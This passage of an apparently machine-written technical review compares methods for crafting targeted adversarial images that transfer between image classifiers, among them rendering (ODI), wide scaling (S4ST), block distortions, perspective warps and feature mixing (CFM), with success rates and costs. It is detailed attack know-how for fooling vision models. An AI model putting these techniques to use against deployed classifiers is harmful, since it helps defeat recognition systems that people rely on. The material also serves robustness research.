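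This selection probably inflates the results a little, but it can't account for most of the gain. An attacker who used all six objects would average 39.7% from DenseNet-121 instead of 42.6%, still 15.5 points above RDI. Choosing 25° instead of 35° lowers the success rate on Inception-v3 by about two points, and the worst background lowers it by 1.4. Choosing a single object is riskier, since someone who picked the ball would have concluded that rendering doesn't work. Byun and colleagues also saw gains in a face-verification test in which they changed little except the object pool and the angle range.

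### Defended victims and small images

DI and RDI alone never succeeded on the two adversarially trained victims, which are versions of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2. ODI alone reached success rates of at most 0.7% on the first and 1.7% on the second. With VT, the best rates were 4.6% and 8.7%, both from ResNet-50.

Byun's team calls this improvement surprising and noteworthy. The improvement is real, since 87 hits in 1,000 are far too many to be chance with 1,000 classes. But even the attack that uses the most compute fails on more than nine in ten images. VT also accounts for much of the success, because RDI with VT reaches 1.7% on the defended Inception-ResNet-v2, the same as ODI without VT. A surrogate with the victim's architecture doesn't help much. Images built on the ordinary Inception-v3 with ODI and VT hit the target on its adversarially trained version only 1.9% of the time,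 less than half the rate of images built on ResNet-50.

Small images remain a problem too. When the camera is furthest away, the print fills about 71% of the frame's width, so a 299-pixel photograph is still about 212 pixels wide. A 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image rendered at its original size would shrink to about 23 pixels, before any loss from turning the object. Byun's team does not report testing whether enlarging such images first would help.

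## Can flat image transformations do as well as rendering?

In targeted attacks from ResNet-50, resizing the image over a wide enough range works about as well as rendering it on 3D objects, as ODI does. In *S4ST*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured an average targeted success rate of 58.0% for random scaling alone and 58.1% for ODI. Their full method, also called S4ST, adds flips, colour changes and separate scaling of different parts of the image. It reached 83.0% in less than a third of ODI's time.

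ODI's large lead over RDI in the tests by Byun and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence for the benefit of rendering than it seemed, because RDI resized images over too narrow a range to show how well a flat transformation can do.

### Cutting, warping and searching

Most flat methods since 2023 change the image much more than DI or RDI does, and they average the gradient over many transformed copies at each step:

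| Method | Change to the image | Copies per step |
|---|---|---|
| Structure-invariant attack (SIA, 2023) | Cuts it into blocks and gives each block its own random transformation | 20 |
| Block shuffle and rotation (BSR, 2024) | Cuts it into blocks, shuffles them and rotates each one slightly | 20 |
| Deformation-constrained warping (DeCoWA, 2024) | Warps it elastically, with an inner optimisation step meant to protect its content | about 20 |
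| L2T (2024) | Learns during the attack which transformations to apply to this image | up to 225 |
| OPS | Combines random transformations with random perturbations | 200 |
| Block stretch and shrink (BSS, 2025) | Stretches some strips of the image and shrinks others | 21 |
| Perspective-invariant attack (PIA, 2026) | Moves its four corners | 20 |

SIA, BSR and DeCoWA come from research on untargeted attacks, but Liu, Peng and colleagues also tested them in targeted attacks. The results for PIA and BSS are all for untargeted attacks, as are the comparisons with L2T and OPS by Liang and colleagues, who proposed PIA.

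The number of copies matters more for targeted attacks because they run for many more steps. An untargeted attack with 200 copies and the usual 10 steps computes 2,000 gradients per image. A targeted attack with 200 copies and 300 steps would compute 60,000, compared with 300 for ODI. Even at 10 steps, L2T took 8.1 seconds per image and OPS took 6.3 in tests by Liang and colleagues, while BSR took 0.7.

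*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Block Stretch and Shrink* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should compare transformations at an equal number of copies. It reports that OPS does about as well as other methods when limited to a few copies, and suggests this is because OPS then tries too few combinations.

Their own method, BSS, cuts the image into strips at random points, keeping the cuts away from the edges and from each other. Each strip gets a random score. The 2026 revision then divides the image's full width among the strips in proportion to their scores. If a 300-pixel-wide image has three strips with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, their new widths are 80, 120 and 100 pixels, regardless of their original widths. The attack does the same along the height. This resizes the parts of the picture but keeps them in order, whereas BSR scrambles them.

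Liu, Ye and colleagues designed BSS on the principle that a good transformation should move the surrogate's attention around the image while keeping the content recognisable. The idea that moving attention helps has weak support. Liu, Peng and colleagues tested three common guides to choosing a transformation: how much it raises the surrogate's loss, how far it shifts the heat map of the regions that matter to the surrogate, and how large the gradients are. These measures often rose with transfer when they varied the settings of one method, but all three correlated only weakly with it across different methods. An attacker could perhaps use heat maps to decide how strongly to apply BSR, but not to choose between BSR and DeCoWA. The weak correlation for gradient size also fits the earlier objection that a sign attack ignores it.

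### Scaling by more than a few per cent

To compare single transformations in targeted attacks, Liu, Peng and colleagues built images on ResNet-50 with momentum, TI, a margin-based version of cross-entropy and 900 iterations. At each iteration, the attack applied the transformation being tested with a probability of 0.9 and at a random strength. They tested the images on seven convolutional networks, the type that most earlier experiments used, and seven vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

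The average targeted success rate was 0.8% with no transformation, 58.0% with scaling, 48.8% with shear (slanting the image) and 48.4% with perspective. Scaling worked best when the image could grow to 2.2 times its width or shrink to 45% of it.

Those limits are far wider than the usual ones. In the same tests, DI and RDI reached 22.4% and 27.3% at their standard settings, and 36.6% and 41.7% after the settings were adjusted. Combining the two methods, so that the image could both grow and shrink by a factor of up to 2.4, raised the rate to 56.8%. The combination requires no mesh, camera or lighting, yet it comes within 1.3 points of ODI, which beat standard RDI by 30.8 points.

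This seems to conflict with the camera tests by Byun and colleagues, in which varying the distance achieved little unless the camera also turned. But those distances changed the picture's size far less, so the tests don't show the effect of scaling by a factor of two. They also used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, which the single-surrogate comparisons for S4ST don't include. Wide scaling might replace a turning camera on ResNet-50 but not on Inception-v3.

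Resizing also seems to matter more than the padding that DI and RDI add. *Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, enlarged the image without padding it. This worked better than DI or RDI at the same range of sizes and the same probability.

Peng and colleagues explain this with what they call the self-universal hypothesis. A photograph usually contains more than the object that determines its label, and changing the scale makes other content more prominent. In their example, ResNet-50 labels a photograph "vase" with high confidence, but when they enlarge the image, the scores of several other classes rival that of "vase". An attack that has to produce the target class at every scale must override all of this content. They compare this to training one perturbation on thousands of different photographs,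 which also improves transfer. In their tests, success rose with more training images and with stronger scaling, though similar curves don't prove a common cause.

The hypothesis also contradicts Lin and colleagues' loss-preserving rule, because Peng and colleagues want changes strong enough to alter how the surrogate responds to the image.

### Is perspective the useful part of rendering?

In the single-transformation tests of targeted attacks, perspective alone reaches 48.4%, about two-thirds of the way from standard RDI to ODI. Shear does just as well without any perspective, and scaling does better, so perspective is not the only distortion that can reproduce much of ODI's gain.

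PIA allows a finer breakdown, although only for untargeted attacks. It moves each corner of the image by up to 30% of the width and height, and works out the distortion that carries the old corners to the new ones. A point $(u,v)$ moves to

$$\left(\frac{a_1u+a_2v+a_3}{D},\; \frac{b_1u+b_2v+b_3}{D}\right), \qquad D=1+c_1u+c_2v$$

The positions of the four corners determine the eight unknowns, $a_1$ to $c_2$, because each corner gives two equations. The terms $c_1$ and $c_2$ create the perspective by making the scale vary across the image. If both are zero, the denominator $D$ equals 1, parallel lines stay parallel, and the transformation is affine.

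By restricting how the corners may move, Liang and colleagues could add one kind of change at a time. These are the untargeted success rates from ResNet-50 on two transformer victims:

| Allowed change | ViT | ConViT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 13.7% |
| Shifting | 43.0% | 36.4% |
| Shifting, and stretching the width and height | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| Any affine change | 47.3% | 41.3% |
| Any perspective change | 55.4% | 49.3% |
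| A random mixture of all four | 60.0% | 54.3% |

Shifting alone provides 64% of the gain from full perspective on both victims. These shifts are large, up to about 90 pixels, whereas the usual blur in targeted attacks simulates shifts of at most 2 pixels. The last step, from affine to perspective, adds 8 points on each victim, a little under a quarter of the gain. In a check that kept the four independent corners, setting $c_1$ and $c_2$ to zero lowered the rate on ViT from 55.4% to 47.6%. The convolutional victims aren't useful for separating these effects, because shifting alone fools them more than 90% of the time.

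The mixture does best because four independently drawn corners almost never produce a simpler transformation. Liang and colleagues calculate that the corners form a parallelogram, which makes the transformation affine, only about 1.4 times in 100,000. PIA therefore draws the corners independently only 40% of the time, and forces a parallelogram in 30% of draws, a rectangle in 20% and a pure shift in 10%.

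The size of each share depends on the order in which the changes are added, because they overlap: a perspective distortion also shifts and resizes most of the picture. The changes that help most in an untargeted attack of 10 steps may also differ from those that help most in a targeted attack of several hundred. But the table shows that perspective adds something that shifting, stretching and slanting don't, so a changing viewpoint may have some value of its own in ODI too.

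### Choosing transformations without the victim

Byun and colleagues compared settings for ODI on the victim models, which a real attacker can't do. Liu, Peng and colleagues propose two substitute measures that need only the surrogate model, and used one to tune S4ST.

Self-alignment measures how well a transformation undoes an overfitted attack. It relies on comparing neighbours. Take 1,000 images and a network's features for each, meaning the numbers that the network computes from the image. For every image, list the 100 others with the most similar features. Then make the same lists from a second set of features and measure the overlap:

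$$\text{alignment}=\frac{1}{k}\,\big|N_A(x)\cap N_B(x)\big|, \qquad k=100$$

Here $N_A(x)$ and $N_B(x)$ are the two lists for image $x$, and the final score is the average over all images. Identical lists score 1. Two random lists would share about 10 of their 100 entries, for a score of 0.10.

On clean photographs, the surrogate and the victims had an alignment of 0.42, so they broadly agreed on which images resemble each other. The team then attacked the images without any transformation. The surrogate's features for the adversarial images had an alignment of 0.10 with its features for the clean ones, which is no better than chance. For the victims, the corresponding figure was 0.32. The attack had wiped out the surrogate's sense of which photographs are alike but only partly disturbed the victims'. (The team treats the victims as barely affected, which seems generous when no change at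 all would score 1.)

To score a transformation, the team applied it to these overfitted adversarial images and measured how much of the surrogate's original neighbour lists it restored. Scaling restored more than the other basic transformations, and over a wider range of strengths. Xie and colleagues reasoned similarly, also starting from transformations that weaken adversarial images.

A high self-alignment score can't be enough by itself, though. ATTA learned a transformation to neutralise adversarial images, but the transformation helped far less than random resizing. Self-alignment measures the effect of one transformation on finished images, not whether the attack could adapt to that transformation over hundreds of steps.

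Self-transferability covers the whole attack. The attacker builds adversarial images with one transformation, then applies a different one to the finished images and checks whether the surrogate still detects the target class:

$$ST=\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\Big[f_t\big(R_s(x^{adv})\big)-f_t\big(R_s(x)\big)\Big]$$

$R_s$ is the test transformation at strength $s$, such as a rotation by some angle, and $f_t$ is the surrogate's probability for the target class. The surrogate applied to a rotated image serves as a proxy for an unknown victim model.

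The team calculated this for 12 existing methods in 40 different settings, with 12 basic test transformations. Images that survived one geometric change tended to survive the others, and the same was true among colour changes. Survival under geometric changes was a poor predictor of survival under colour changes, so an attacker who already uses scaling should gain more from adding colour changes than from adding rotation. Across the same methods and settings, survival under most geometric changes correlated strongly with actual transfer to the 14 victims.

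An automatic search tuned S4ST's four adjustable settings by trying 100 combinations on 50 images and keeping the one with the highest average self-transferability. The search took 2 hours and 15 minutes on one graphics card and did not use any victim model. The team's plots show that average self-transferability broadly followed the real success rate.

The design as a whole was not fully blind, because Peng and colleagues had already published a version of S4ST with the same three components and tested it on 14 victims, where it reached 79.8%. The later paper shows that tuning the settings doesn't require a victim, but the researchers already knew that the design worked. The 50 images also came from the same test set that produced the final scores, though this probably matters little.

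Their face-verification test shows another limit, as average self-transferability had a correlation of only 0.37 with real transfer. Dropping the colour changes and the blocks raised the correlation to 0.78, and testing survival under scaling alone raised it to 0.97. The team had reasons from the surrogate for simplifying the method, but they needed the victims' results to see that the first score was unreliable. An attacker without a victim would not have those results.

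### The three parts of S4ST

At each iteration, S4ST makes these changes to the image:

- It divides the image into six blocks, in a two-by-three grid.
- For each block, with a probability of 0.9, it draws a scale factor between 0.59 and 1.7. Below 1, it shrinks the block and fills the remaining space with black. Above 1, it crops a random patch and enlarges it to the block's full size.
- It applies one random change to the whole image: a flip, or a change in brightness, contrast, saturation or hue.

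At a factor of 1.7, the patch covers 59% of the block's width and height, or about 35% of its area. Cropping before enlarging keeps the input at its normal size, so S4ST avoids the extra computation that DI needs for its larger images.

Each part helps a lot. Scaling the whole image within these limits gave 58.2%, adding flips and colour changes gave 76.8%, adding blocks instead gave 74.3%, and using everything gave 83.0%. The time per image rose only from 1.24 to 1.45 seconds. Removing flips from the full method lowered the result by 2.2 points, but removing any one colour change lowered it by at most 0.4, so the colour changes can evidently substitute for one another.

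Byun's team never tested ODI without its random lighting. If adding colour changes to scaling helps this much, the lighting may contribute more to ODI than its mild range suggests.

### S4ST against ODI and the other flat methods

The table compares the methods in targeted attacks with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, using the same loss and 900 iterations. Each ten-copy figure is the midpoint of two published averages, one for the seven convolutional victims and one for the seven transformer victims. T-Aug and H-Aug are targeted methods that randomly combine several transformations, chosen because they shift the surrogate's attention.

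| Method | One copy per step | Ten copies per step | Time per image, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODI | 58.1% | 75.3% | 5.11 s |
| SIA | 58.3% | 67.3% | 1.55 s |
| DeCoWA | 58.4% | 65.6% | 2.78 s |
| BSR | 60.0% | 67.1% | 1.84 s |
| T-Aug | 65.5% | 75.0% | 1.33 s |
| H-Aug | 68.8% | 81.9% | 5.64 s |
| S4ST | 83.0% | 89.8% | 1.45 s |

The team's version of ODI seems sound. It reached the target class on Inception-v3 64.3% of the time, close to the 67.4% that Byun and colleagues reported with a different loss and fewer iterations.

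With one copy, rendering (ODI) and the three older flat methods perform about equally well. With ten, ODI gains 17 points and those three gain 7 to 9, which puts ODI at least 8 points ahead. Earlier tests with DI found that ten random resizes per step hardly helped, probably because mild resizes all give similar gradients. Renders differ much more, so averaging over them can help more, but ten renders take roughly ten times as long as one. S4ST with a single copy still beats ODI with ten.

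ODI's standing against the older flat methods also depends on the surrogate. On convolutional victims with one copy per step, the results were:

| Surrogate | ODI | SIA | DeCoWA | BSR | S4ST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.7% | 74.5% | 73.3% | 77.2% | 92.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 61.2% | 65.2% | 56.8% | 63.8% | 86.7% |
| VGG-16 | 51.0% | 44.2% | 59.7% | 43.8% | 76.8% |
| ViT | 20.0% | 7.9% | 6.4% | 15.5% | 50.3% |

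S4ST performs best on every surrogate, though it was tuned only on ResNet-50. The ranking of the other flat methods varies with the surrogate. Excluding S4ST, DeCoWA performs best on VGG-16 but worst when the surrogate is a transformer, where ODI performs best.

These results don't show that a 3D scene is a bad starting point, because S4ST combines wide scaling with flips, colour changes and blocks, while ODI ran at its published settings, which vary the picture's size much less. A fair test of rendering would give ODI the same range of sizes and the same additions, then compare it with S4ST at equal running time. Until someone does that, an attacker has little reason to spend computing time on rendering.

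### Why would scaling carry over between networks?

Liu, Peng and colleagues attribute the effect to how classifiers are trained. Most learn from random crops of each photograph, scaled to a standard size, so even very different networks learn to recognise objects at many scales. A perturbation that works at many scales may exploit something these networks have in common.

They tested this on three versions of ResNet-50: one trained with standard random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of the photograph, one with milder crops covering at least 41%, and one without random crops. The versions with weaker cropping produced images that transferred less well when used as surrogates, and were harder to fool when used as victims. Scaling-based attacks still did best when the surrogate was the version without random crops, so they conclude that photographs also teach some tolerance of scale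 because they show objects at many sizes.

Weaker cropping also makes the classifier less accurate, and a poorly trained surrogate might transfer badly for reasons other than the cropping itself. Accuracy on ImageNet was 76.1% with standard crops, 75.2% with milder ones and 69.0% with none. The version with milder crops is the better test because it loses less than a percentage point of accuracy.

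In a July 2026 revision of their paper, Liu, Ye and colleagues look instead at the surrogate's early layers. The surrogate can be written as $f(x)=g(h(x))$, where $h$ is the first few layers and $g$ is the rest. Every transformed copy produces a different early response $h(T(x))$, so averaging the gradients over many copies resembles attacking several networks with different early layers. The team argues that this helps most when the responses vary in ways that other architectures share.

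The revised method applies BSS, which changes the local texture and edges that early layers respond to, and then a perspective distortion, which changes the overall layout. Together they roughly imitate a picture on a curved surface viewed from an angle, so the method is a natural flat-image alternative to ODI.

Comparing early responses across architectures is awkward, because a convolutional network and a transformer store them in different forms. The team therefore compares how each network reacts to the same set of transformed views:

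$$\Delta_i=h(T_i(x))-h(x), \qquad R_h[i,j]=\frac{\operatorname{mean}(\Delta_i-\Delta_j)^2}{\tau_h}$$

$\Delta_i$ is the change that view $i$ causes in the early response. $R_h[i,j]$ is small if views $i$ and $j$ cause similar changes. The mean squared size of the changes, $\tau_h$, puts the values for both networks on one scale. The "gap" is the average absolute difference between the $R_h$ tables for ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B/16. A small gap means that views that cause similar changes in one network tend to do so in the other.

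The attack results fit this explanation but could fit others too. With five surrogates, 11 victims and 21 copies per step, the revised method had the highest success rate in more of the comparisons than any rival. This shows that the two distortions work well together, but not why. ResNet-18 was also often a better surrogate than the much deeper ResNet-101, and the team suggests that its early layers preserve more useful variation. But the two networks also differ in nearly all their later layers, so the comparison can't show whether the early layers are responsible.

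The gap describes how networks react to transformations of a clean photograph, not to an adversarial perturbation. The account would be more persuasive if the gap could predict, before any attack, which of several untried transformations will make attacks transfer best. All of the team's attacks are untargeted and run for 10 steps, so the account has not been tested on the harder, targeted case, in which the early responses must lead different networks to the same wrong class.

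## What do local crops, repeated targets and mixed features add?

Mixing features inside the surrogate raises targeted success the most, and it takes much less computation than rendering. Zeng and colleagues generated adversarial images on ResNet-50 and tested them on four other networks. The logit attack with DI, TI and momentum had an average targeted success rate of 38.6%. Self-universality, which adds crops of the photograph, reached 42.2%. Adding the Everywhere attack, which targets the class in many small blocks, raised the logit attack's rate to 49.7%. Clean feature mixup, which mixes features inside the surrogate, reached 60.9%.

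### Making one perturbation work on many pictures

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a classifier give the same label to almost any photograph. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, reasoned that such patterns should also transfer between models. A pattern that works on any photograph needs features of the target class strong enough to outweigh everything else in the picture, and networks trained on the same images should have learned similar features for that class.

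They checked this on DenseNet-121. For each test image, they built one perturbation with the plain iterated attack and another with DI, TI and momentum added. They then applied each perturbation to all the other test images and counted how often the network predicted the target class. The perturbations built with DI, TI and momentum always worked on more images, and that attack is also known to transfer better. But the test compares only two attacks, so it can't show that universality causes transfer.

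Building a truly universal perturbation takes many photographs. The self-universality attack uses pieces of a single one instead:

1. Crop a random region covering 10% of the clean photograph's area, and enlarge it to full size.
2. Add the same perturbation to the whole photograph and to the enlarged crop.
3. Apply DI to both and run them through the surrogate.
4. Push both towards the target class, and make their features at a middle layer more alike.

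Leaving out DI, the loss is

$$L = J(x+\delta,\,t) + J(\hat x+\delta,\,t) - \lambda\,\cos\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(\hat x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\hat x$ is the enlarged crop, and $F$ is the surrogate's features at the chosen layer. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.001.

A square crop of this size from a 299-pixel-wide photograph is about 95 pixels wide, so the attack enlarges it roughly threefold. The perturbation keeps its size, whereas scaling attacks such as S4ST enlarge the photograph and the perturbation together.

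### Crops or matching features?

Self-universality raised average success across all twelve source-target pairs of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 after 300 iterations from 9.8% to 17.4% with cross-entropy, but only from 22.6% to 25.6% with the logit loss. It also starts slowly. With cross-entropy, attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 succeeded less often with self-universality than without it after 20 iterations (6.2% against 27.1%) and after 100, but more often after 300 (54.2% against 44.3%).

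Wei and colleagues think the gain is smaller with the logit loss because a logit can grow without limit, while the cosine can't exceed 1. A more specific reason may be that cross-entropy's gradient shrinks during the attack and the logit loss's doesn't. By the time the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 99.9%, cross-entropy's gradient has shrunk to about a thousandth, which matches the feature term's weight of 0.001. If the two gradients are otherwise of similar size, the feature term then affects the direction of the step as much as the classification loss does. With the logit loss, its influence should stay minor.

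The ablation, which used only cross-entropy, fits this account. Adding the crop alone raised the average from 9.8% to 10.9%, and also adding the feature term raised it to 15.6%. This counts against the universality argument, because the crop is what makes the perturbation work on a second picture, and alone it added only 1.1 points. The two parts could contribute in quite different proportions with the logit loss.

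Local crops helped wherever in the photograph they came from. In attacks from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the success rate was 18.4% without self-universality, 33.0% with crops from the centre, 33.6% with crops from the corners, and 39.4% with crops from anywhere. Replacing the crop with random noise lowered it to 3.1%. The team says that noise makes it hard for the attack to converge. They didn't try crops from other photographs, which would help test whether the benefit comes from universality.

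Peng and colleagues adopted the self-universal hypothesis and also claimed that simple scaling is both sufficient and necessary for better targeted transfer. "Necessary" seems too strong, given how well shear alone did in the S4ST tests.

Self-universality is no cheap replacement for ODI. It took 2.3 seconds per image and ODI took 2.6, but their success rates from ResNet-50 were far apart:

| Victim | Self-universality, logit loss | ODI | ODI + self-universality |
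|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 75.5% | 89.9% | 92.8% |
| VGG-16 | 66.9% | 81.0% | 91.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 11.6% | 66.9% | 72.0% |

The two do combine well, especially on VGG-16.

### Putting the target class everywhere

The Everywhere attack is meant to add features of the target class to every part of the image, because the attacker can't know which parts the victim model will use to classify it.

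At each step, the attack applies DI to the adversarial image and divides the result into a four-by-four grid. It picks nine of the 16 blocks at random and makes a new image from each, keeping that block and filling the rest with the dataset's average colour. The surrogate then receives ten images, the nine blocks and the complete picture, all with the same target class:

$$L=J(u,t)+\sum_{b\in B}J(m_b\odot u,\;t), \qquad u=T(x_i)$$

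$B$ is the set of nine blocks, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The mask $m_b$ is 1 inside block $b$ and 0 outside it. The network's input is centred on the average colour, so pixels outside the block become that colour. Each block has to look like the target class on its own. TI, momentum and clipping follow as usual.

Zeng and colleagues ran 200 iterations and averaged the results over four victims for each surrogate:

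| Surrogate | Logit | Logit + Everywhere | Self-universality | Self-universality + Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.6% | 49.7% | 42.2% | 50.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2% | 38.5% | 28.8% | 39.8% |
| VGG-16 | 7.7% | 15.2% | 9.6% | 16.0% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.1% | 8.4% | 3.0% | 7.8% |

Everywhere improves the attack with every surrogate. Adding self-universality to Everywhere gains about a point at most, and nothing with Inception-v3, so the two methods may have largely the same effect.

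The gains are proportionally larger on transformers. With ResNet-50 as the source model, Everywhere raised the logit attack's success rate from 13.4% to 28.8% on Swin and from 2.7% to 9.2% on ViT. The team speculates that attacking in blocks suits the way transformers divide an image into patches.

### Does it work by matching where models look?

With Everywhere, the surrogate's hot region covered about 64% of the victim's on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 and 50% on Inception-v3, a gain of at least 25 percentage points for each victim. However, this measure also rises if the surrogate's hot region simply grows, and a region that filled the whole image would score 100% against any victim.

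The team's universal perturbations are better evidence that Everywhere places the target throughout the image. The team started from a plain grey image instead of a photograph and built one perturbation for each of 100 target classes. For the target "chickadee" on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the ordinary logit attack produced one large bird, while adding Everywhere produced at least four small ones. The perturbations also worked on more photographs. With cross-entropy on VGG-16, Everywhere raised the success rate across the 1,000 test images from 19.2% to 61.5%. Everywhere therefore makes perturbations more universal although it isn't designed to, which may be why adding self-universality helps so little.

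The supplement offers another explanation. Ordinary attacks build large patterns that depend on distant parts of the image acting together, and earlier research linked such interactions to poor transfer. An attack on a single block can't rely on these interactions. Attacking blocks should help under either explanation, so the success rates can't distinguish between them.

Success rose with the number of blocks and levelled off at about ten. The grid size hardly mattered, except that a three-by-three grid did worse. The team attributes this to a lack of randomness, because an attack that samples nine blocks from that grid uses all of them at every step. But an attack that uses all 16 blocks of the larger grid is no more random, and the team reports no drop there. Perhaps the three-by-three grid's bigger blocks are less useful.

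Using ten images per step also takes roughly ten times as much computation. Extra copies alone don't explain the gain in transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, where Everywhere added 13.2 points and averaging ten random resizes per step added only 0.3. On VGG-16, the gains were closer, at 7.4 and 4.1 points.

RDI, an improved resizing method, is a stronger competitor to Everywhere. With ResNet-50 as the source model, Everywhere with DI reached 69.3% on VGG-16, 78.5% on DenseNet-121 and 22.3% on Inception-v3. In the original ODI tests, RDI with one image per step scored 1.5 points lower on VGG-16, but 4.4 points higher on DenseNet-121 and 10.1 points higher on Inception-v3. RDI ran for 300 iterations instead of 200, but still used far fewer passes through the network. Zeng's team did not compare Everywhere with RDI or ODI, and gave no running times.

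### Mixing parts of several copies

Liu and Lyu (2024), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Local Mixup*, blend regions of differently transformed copies. Their attack, IDAA, makes ten copies of the adversarial image and pairs them at random. It picks a region in each copy of a pair and replaces the first region with

$$R_1' = \lambda R_1 + (1-\lambda)R_2$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. It repeats this three times before running the surrogate.

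IDAA also replaces clipping. If $l$ and $h$ are the lowest and highest changes allowed for a pixel value, the attack writes the actual change as

$$r = l + (h-l)\,\frac{\tanh(w)+1}{2}$$

and adjusts $w$. Whatever value $w$ takes, $r$ stays within the limits. The step size also varies from pixel to pixel, depending on how large that pixel's past gradients were.

From ResNet-50, IDAA reached a targeted success rate of 42.5% on DenseNet-121 and 14.6% on Inception-v3. SIA, the strongest baseline, reached 34.9% and 6.4% with the same number of copies. But IDAA and SIA differ in their transformations, loss, step rule and mixing, so IDAA's lead can't be credited to local mixup alone. The experiment also left out ODI, used a perturbation budget of about 18 instead of 16, and ran the attacks for only 10 iterations. Rankings from such short targeted attacks have proved unreliable before.

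### Competition inside the network

Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023) moved the mixing into the network in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*. They were concerned that an attack may settle early on a few features that affect the surrogate but not the victim. They therefore made the perturbation compete with signals for the true class and for other classes, so that it has to use a wider range of features.

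Optimising real competing perturbations would need extra backward passes. Clean feature mixup, or CFM, imitates them with features from unaltered photographs:

1. Attach a small module to every fully connected layer and to the deeper convolution layers, usually those after the second pooling layer. Earlier layers are left alone, because mixing their large, detailed outputs could disrupt the attack too much.
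2. Run a batch of 20 clean images through the surrogate once. Each module stores its layer's outputs, before the activation function discards any information.
3. At each step of the attack, each module switches on with a probability of 0.1. Otherwise it passes its layer's output along unchanged.
4. An active module shuffles the stored features among the images in the batch, so an image may receive its own clean features or another's.
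5. The module mixes them into the current features, with a separate random ratio for each channel.

A channel is one of the many feature maps that a layer produces. For image $i$, the mixing formula is

$$f_i' = (1-\alpha_i)\odot f_i + \alpha_i\odot f^{\,clean}_{s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the image whose stored features the shuffle assigns to image $i$, and each ratio in $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and 0.75. Suppose the perturbation has raised a channel's value to 4, the stored value is 1 and the ratio is 0.6. The next layer receives 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The gradient that flows back through this channel also shrinks to 40%, so at this step the attack depends more on channels with less mixing.

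When an image receives its own clean features, the formula has a simple meaning. It can be rewritten as

$$f_i' = f_i^{\,clean} + (1-\alpha_i)\odot\big(f_i-f_i^{\,clean}\big)$$

When the mixed-in features come from the same photograph, the bracket is the change the attack has made to the features, and the module weakens that change by a random amount in each channel. Part of the bracket also comes from resizing, because the attack resizes its input at each step. In a batch of 20, this happens about one time in 20. Otherwise, the mixed-in features come from another photograph and pull towards that photograph's class.

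### Results against rendering

Byun and colleagues used the logit loss, TI, momentum and 300 iterations. Their published averages include the surrogate itself as a victim, which adds several points to every method. Without it, the averages over the other nine networks, and the times on one Titan Xp graphics card, are:

| Surrogate | RDI | ODI | CFM + RDI | Time, ODI | Time, CFM + RDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
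| ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 9.1 s | 3.7 s |
| DenseNet-121 | 28.8% | 52.4% | 62.8% | 9.1 s | 3.7 s |
| Inception-v3 | 4.9% | 21.7% | 32.9% | 6.7 s | 3.0 s |

CFM adds less than half a second to RDI on ResNet-50, because it needs only one extra forward pass to store the features and a little arithmetic at each step. It beats ODI on average with every surrogate and takes less than half the time.

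CFM doesn't beat ODI on every target model. With ResNet-50 as the source model, ODI did slightly better on Inception-ResNet-v2 and on the transformers ViT and ConViT, and clearly better on PiT (29.1% against 24.7%). CFM was well ahead on two other transformer-based classifiers, LeViT and Twins.

Feature mixing adds to the benefit of input diversification rather than replacing it. The *Appendix for Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* reports average success rates for attacks crafted on ResNet-50 and tested on ten harder victim models. CFM without resizing reached 9.3%, RDI without feature mixing reached 17.5%, and the two together reached 42.8%. Resizing changes the network's input while mixing disturbs its internal features, so each may prevent some overfitting that the other doesn't.

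CFM also works on the small CIFAR-10 images, where the team could not apply ODI. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding CFM to RDI raised the average success rate from 57.6% to 89.3%. With Inception-v3, RDI with variance tuning reached 48.0%, compared with 41.7% for CFM, but took five times as long.

### Does the interference have to come from clean images?

For the ablation, the team used a surrogate that had received mild adversarial training and tested on the same ten harder victims. All of these attacks included RDI:

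| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| No feature mixing | 41.0% |
| Full CFM | 61.9% |
| One ratio for all channels | 61.0% |
| Features of the other images under attack | 59.2% |
| Each image's own clean features only | 55.7% |

Mixing in an image's own clean features provides about 70% of the gain, even though these features mostly weaken the perturbation's effect. Mixing in features from other images adds 6 points. Using a separate mixing ratio for each channel makes hardly any difference.

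Byun's team concludes from the 59.2% result that clean features are important. But the version that produced this result keeps most of the gain, and it is arguably closer to the original idea, since its mixed-in features come from images being pushed towards other target classes. Interference clearly helps, but the ablation doesn't show that it has to represent a competing class. Random noise of the same strength, or weakening random channels, would be a useful comparison.

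The team chose the mixing probability and the maximum ratio by comparing nine combinations on the same victim models. All nine beat RDI, with averages from 50.3% to 61.9%, but two fell short of ODI's 53.1%. An attacker who chose the settings without such a comparison would probably still gain, though perhaps less than in the published results. The attacker would also need a few other photographs, but a batch of five worked as well as a batch of 20.

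### Combining feature mixing with other attacks

Replacing RDI with ODI inside CFM helped with one surrogate and hurt with the other. With the ordinary ResNet-50, it raised the average on the harder victims from 42.8% to 46.0%, but the time per image rose from 3.7 to 9.1 seconds. With the adversarially trained surrogate, it lowered the average from 61.9% to 53.0%, the same average as ODI without CFM. For the ordinary surrogate, adding brightness scaling (SI) to CFM with RDI raised the average further, to 53.0%, but took 18.3 seconds per image.

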